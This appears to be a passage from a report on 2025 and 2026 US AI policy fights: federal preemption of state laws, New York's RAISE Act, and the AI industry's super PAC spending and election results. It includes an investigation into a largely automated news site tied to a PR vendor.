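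Trump added exceptions that the leaked draft lacked, for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The exceptions apply only to the bill his advisers were to write, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law. Sacks promised at the signing that the administration would not go after child-safety laws (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*).

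States kept legislating, and Illinois passed its frontier AI law the following summer. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws and has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

Leamer kept asking for legislation. He repeated his complaint about the patchwork to Semafor that December, and on 28 January 2026 he signed the coalition letter asking Congress for temporary preemption. The 43 signatories, mostly from free-market groups and trade associations, thanked Trump for his "foresight" but didn't mention the order. The copy published as Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026) lists that group's chief lobbyist first. Leamer appears seventh, in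 alphabetical order of organisation, so his signature is evidence that he joined the coalition but not that he organised it.

### From the White House framework to the Great American AI Act

Trump's advisers published the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 20 March 2026 and called on Congress to turn its recommendations into law by the end of the year (Proskauer, *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*, 2026). Its first section is about protecting children, the subject on which Blackburn had broken with Cruz. On 18 March, she had released her own 291-page draft, mainly on children's safety and copyright. Duball's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* presented the draft as a possible starting point for the preemption law that the White House wanted.

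Leamer praised the White House framework. *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the framework's protections for free speech and its recognition that a few child-safety rules would not be enough to win a ban on all state AI laws. But the post still opposed the framework because it would override the most important state laws and put almost nothing in their place, not even transparency requirements for frontier developers.

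Attitudes in Washington toward the risks of frontier AI changed in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Bullock described a remarkable shift among Trump officials, who had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks.

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) explained that lawmakers circulate such drafts for comment before introducing a bill. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years and, during that time, required large frontier developers to manage catastrophic risks, report incidents and undergo audits. Bloomberg Government published the sponsors' argument that people's protections should not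 depend on their zip code.

The draft cut the 2025 moratorium's period from ten years to three and added the federal rules it had lacked. Trahan had signed the November letter against blocking state laws without a "meaningful federal alternative", so she could support this draft without contradicting herself. The draft was harder for Leamer to accept because it combined the single standard he had campaigned for with the kind of reporting and oversight he had attacked Anthropic for seeking.

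The concessions did not satisfy the safety groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but argued that a federal standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He thought states had already done far more on child safety and consumer protection.

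On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier safety part as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described the bill's audits and transparency reports. The duties would vary with the developer's size. The sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state laws, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

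### Where the legislation stands in December 2026

By August some supporters of federal AI rules saw preemption as the main obstacle to passing them. Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, warned that it could defeat a bill whose safety provisions had broader support. Knapp works for Steinhauser's group and wants states to keep their powers, but preemption was a real obstacle. More than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed overriding their laws, and the White House was reportedly looking for other priorities to pair with preemption.

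In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). By the end of the month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026).

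Democrats won both chambers in November. As of early December, Congress had not passed a law preempting state AI laws, and the White House's deadline was weeks away. The FRONTIER Act will expire if Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

From January, Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach a vote. A moratorium on state AI laws with no federal duties is therefore very unlikely, because so many Democrats opposed one in 2025. But Trump can veto a stricter law, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw this as an opening for light federal regulation that both sides could accept. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means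 for AI Policy*, also thought the new Congress could produce a federal standard, but did not expect the election to end the patchwork of state laws.

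## Election spending, the Alex Bores race and complaints about methods

The Leading the Future network also spent heavily on congressional races. Its super PACs paid for the election advertising, while Build American AI campaigned on issues. Leading the Future itself mostly passed money to its affiliates. By late April 2026, it had given $10 million each to Think Big, its Democratic arm, and American Mission, its Republican arm. It had reported no spending of its own for or against federal candidates, according to a complaint to the FEC by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center (2026). News reports still tend to name Leading the Future as the spender.

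The network's most expensive congressional campaign was against Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who used to work for the data company Palantir. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes.

### How Hochul weakened the RAISE Act

The RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than the version that takes effect in January. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the entire text with language almost identical to California's SB 53. Her version dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that she treated it as her best offer and that talks seemed to stall for a while.

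The sponsors won back some of what Hochul had removed. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of the 15 days she had offered, and must describe in detail how they will handle risks. But the ban on releasing dangerous models did not return, and Morrison Foerster noted that the maximum fines fell by 90%.

| | Bill the legislature passed | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Models that pose an unreasonable risk of harm | Developers may not release them | No ban, but safety plans must include a warning |
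| Test for the heaviest duties | Computing cost | Revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The change from computing cost to revenue matters because an AI developer can raise billions from investors while selling very little. City & State added that the original test would also have covered developers in countries such as China, who tend to have lower revenue.

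Hochul signed the stricter bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it the following year. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she wrote that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement". Bores still called the outcome a victory because New York had gone further than California.

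### The campaign against Bores

In October 2025 Bores entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, where the Democratic candidate almost always wins the general election. The next month, while Hochul was still deciding what to do with his bill, the super PAC Leading the Future made him its first target. An early ad warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an NPR story, quoted the ad and credited a screenshot of the campaign's advertising to Think Big. Leamer was making much the same argument to Congress.

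The network spent about $8 million against Bores, yet it says it supports the law he sponsored. Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two heads, cited that support when he denied that the group opposes state laws. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) explained that the group supported the law because of Hochul's changes, and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version.

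These positions are compatible but don't fully explain the spending. The Campaign Legal Center put the network's advertising against Bores at a little over $2.4 million in early May. Most of the $8 million was therefore spent in the last weeks before the June primary, months after Hochul had secured her changes. Micah Lasher, another assemblyman in the race, had co-sponsored the same law but did not face similar attacks. The network may have feared that Bores would push for a stricter law in Congress. Molly White, who tracks the industry's political money, told NPR that one junior member would have little influence on federal AI law. She thought the super PACs mainly wanted to warn other candidates.

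Bores's supporters spent about twice as much as his opponents. Stan put the rival Public First network's spending at about $15 million, and WYSU reported another $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen launched. Fortune (2026) reported that the groups backing Bores spent $19 million in total.

On 23 June Lasher won with 39% of the vote and Bores came second. Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them. He was speaking loosely, since OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs and Anthropic donated to Public First Action on the condition that the money not be used for elections.

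### Did the spending decide the race?

Think Big's advertising may have caused Bores's defeat, but the result doesn't show that it did. Outside spending for him far exceeded outside spending against him, so he should have won if spending alone decided the race.

The attacks may have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and argued in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the backlash had brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin shares Bores's position on AI, but others had made similar observations earlier. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, wrote that Bores was far from the lead when the super PAC chose him as its first target, and that being targeted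 helped his campaign. Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, reported the day before the vote that he had gained support since the attacks began.

The attacks didn't necessarily cause Bores's rise, because his supporters were also spending millions on him. If he lost by only a few thousand votes, $8 million of hostile advertising could easily have made the difference. The attacks might have made him a serious candidate by drawing attention to him, and then helped defeat him.

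Even if the spending decided the race, the network gained little on policy. Lasher had also backed the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centres. According to a news story that Encode republished, the AI policy writer Dean Ball thought it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have supported Bores. The group's election-night statement did not mention Bores by name but expressed support for "strong and smart guardrails".

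On whether the spending frightens other candidates, Axios pointed to Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he attacked AI super PACs during his campaign for the state Senate. He won his race the same day Bores lost. One legislator is weak evidence either way, since politicians who quietly decide not to sponsor a bill don't make the news.

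### Build American AI's data centre campaign

In August 2026 Build American AI announced a campaign for data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It planned to spend millions of dollars on advertising, local organising, research and press coverage, and to expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. The nonprofit told Axios that for now it was focusing on the issue rather than particular races, although its new super PAC, Building the Future, can support and oppose candidates.

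Build American AI argued that America needs the buildings and power supply to lead in AI, but that construction "must benefit communities first". It offered Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models, though their policies differ a good deal. Georgia gives data centres tax exemptions, while Governor Greg Abbott of Texas wants companies to pay for their own infrastructure and has paused new grid approvals until an audit is complete. The group praised Abbott's approach of making companies pay for what they consume. This was a considerable concession for an industry group that wants faster construction, and probably a sign of how unpopular data centres had become.

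Leamer wants Congress to stop states from writing their own AI rules, but here his group asked state legislatures for particular policies. The two aims can coexist because Trump's executive order had exempted data-centre infrastructure from the planned preemption bill.

In November, voters in ten states voted against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, one of the campaign's first three states. The votes show how much opposition the campaign faced, but they are poor evidence about the campaign itself, which targeted state legislatures and had been running for only about three months.

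### Paid supporters and anonymous accounts

Several complaints about Build American AI concern how it presents its public support. By spring 2026 the group was advertising more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used Google and Meta data to show that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on ads that collected sign-ups, or roughly a dollar per supporter. The list is weak evidence for the "broad public demand" Leamer claimed when he launched the preemption campaign, because clicking on an ad takes little commitment. However, campaigns of all kinds recruit this way, and the people on the list did sign up.

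Build American AI also offered the journalist Taylor Lorenz money to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

Lorenz later worked with Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, on a report about two anonymous X accounts. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI, and "John Doomer" posed as one of them. Johnston and Lorenz alleged that both accounts had links to Build American AI. One John Doomer post showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks later, the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was attacked, and people connected to the super PAC blamed this kind of language from AI's critics.

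If Build American AI was behind John Doomer, it was falsely attributing violent statements to its opponents, which is much worse than leaving its name off an advertisement. Obsolete quotes the posts but does not explain how Johnston and Lorenz traced the accounts. Build American AI replied that the accounts were not a core part of its strategy. The group did not deny involvement, and its reply suggests some connection, but it did not admit that its staff wrote or approved the posts.

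### The automated news site

Johnston had earlier investigated The Wire by Acutus, a website that described its articles as independent journalism. He began after Calvin received an interview request from a "Michael Chen", who offered only written questions. Johnston could not find Chen anywhere else online. For *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026), he ran the site's 94 articles through a program that detects AI writing. The program classified 69% as entirely AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated, and three articles as human-written.

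Detectors make mistakes, but the site's own code supported the finding. It contained a button for generating a story draft and fields for an "AI interviewer". The site also recorded the time of each editing step. Typically, someone took 44 seconds to resolve all the problems the automated reviewer had flagged, then published the article ten seconds later. This is good evidence that the site was largely automated.

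The link to Leading the Future was much weaker at first. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, president of the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus's listed clients include Targeted Victory, a consultancy co-founded by Leading the Future's other head, Zac Moffatt. Johnston also thought the site's AI articles shared the super PAC's talking points, but only about 15% of its articles dealt with AI. Other articles favoured drug companies, cryptocurrency and Republican Senate candidates, which would fit a public relations firm serving many clients. Johnston qualified his suggestion that the super PAC was using the site with "if I'm right", and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the evidence "not a smoking gun".

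Leading the Future then replied that it had not known about Acutus, but that it appeared "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended its work with the vendor. This partly confirmed the connection, but leaves open what the vendor used Acutus for and whether the network's money paid for any articles. Obsolete describes the vendor as working for Build American AI, though the reply came from the super PAC. Acutus stopped publishing after the story broke, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

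### The complaint about hidden payments

The Campaign Legal Center's complaint of 5 May 2026 accuses two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, of hiding which firms they pay. It does not accuse Build American AI of breaking the law. The super PACs themselves reported that Think Big had paid 96.8% of the $6.7 million it had spent to Lantern Production Consultants, and that American Mission had paid 94.4% of its $4.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group.

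The complaint alleges that the two companies are shells that pass the money on to the firms doing the work. Both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and use mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither has a website or any known client outside the network. On paper, Lantern alone supplied polling, research, television advertising, direct mail and text messages when it was only a few months old.

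Whether this breaks the law depends on how independent the companies are. If Think Big hired an established advertising agency that hired a film crew, it would have to name only the agency under a 1983 FEC opinion. But if Think Big's own people had set up the agency just to pay the crew, the FEC could require Think Big to name the crew as well. In that opinion, the FEC considered whether the vendor had separate staff, negotiated at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The complaint makes a strong circumstantial case on the last point, but it concedes that public records don't show whether either company has its own employees.

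The super PACs may have a defence in a 2022 case, in which three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint about another committee. They reasoned that a committee has to name the final recipient only if the first company it pays is a mere conduit. The Campaign Legal Center thinks this reading is wrong, and also argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge are conduits. An investigation could settle whether they are. But by May the FEC had gone more than a year without the four commissioners it needs to open one, and NOTUS expected that complaints might wait months or even years.

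### Why the win rate looked so good

By early July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, CNBC reported. Two had not yet faced voters, and only Jesse Jackson Jr., in Illinois, had lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

Both records look better than they are because super PACs can choose candidates who are going to win anyway. A super PAC that backs three candidates in close races and loses all three can still report a 90% win rate if it also gives small sums to 27 candidates in safe seats. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found this pattern at Fairshake, the super PAC on which Leading the Future is modelled. Fairshake claimed a win rate of about 92%, but its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

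A lobby can still benefit from backing safe candidates. A member of Congress may be grateful for help she didn't need, and may worry about who will get the money next time. But her victory doesn't show whether the money changed votes, and it shows little about what voters think of preemption. Fortune found that in the Illinois primaries in March, ads from AI and cryptocurrency super PACs focused on opposing Trump and mentioned their industries only occasionally.

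### The November results

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. Stan estimated that the network spent about $10 million on the general election and noted that it mostly backed candidates in safe seats.

The network made one large bet, on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her, according to Stan, though Gage found only $3.2 million in FEC records. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint and Laurie Buckhout, the network's candidates in competitive House races in Montana and North Carolina, also lost.

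Gage concluded that the network had lost every competitive general-election race it entered. That may be slightly too harsh, because Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat the network supported, beat a Republican backed by Public First. Gage lists his win separately from those in safe seats.

The candidates' party probably mattered more than their position on AI. Graham, Flint and Buckhout were all Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of its Republicans lost. If voters had mainly been punishing the AI industry's allies, Republicans who favoured stronger safeguards should have done better. Still, 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote, and the local ballot measures leave little doubt that many voters opposed data centres.

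Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Leading the Future described its work as "a multi-cycle effort" and said that 2028 would show "who actually cares". The group has enough money left to continue, and a lobby may need several elections to build relationships in Congress. But the Fairshake model also relies on politicians fearing that the super PAC can defeat them, and they had less reason to fear that after November.
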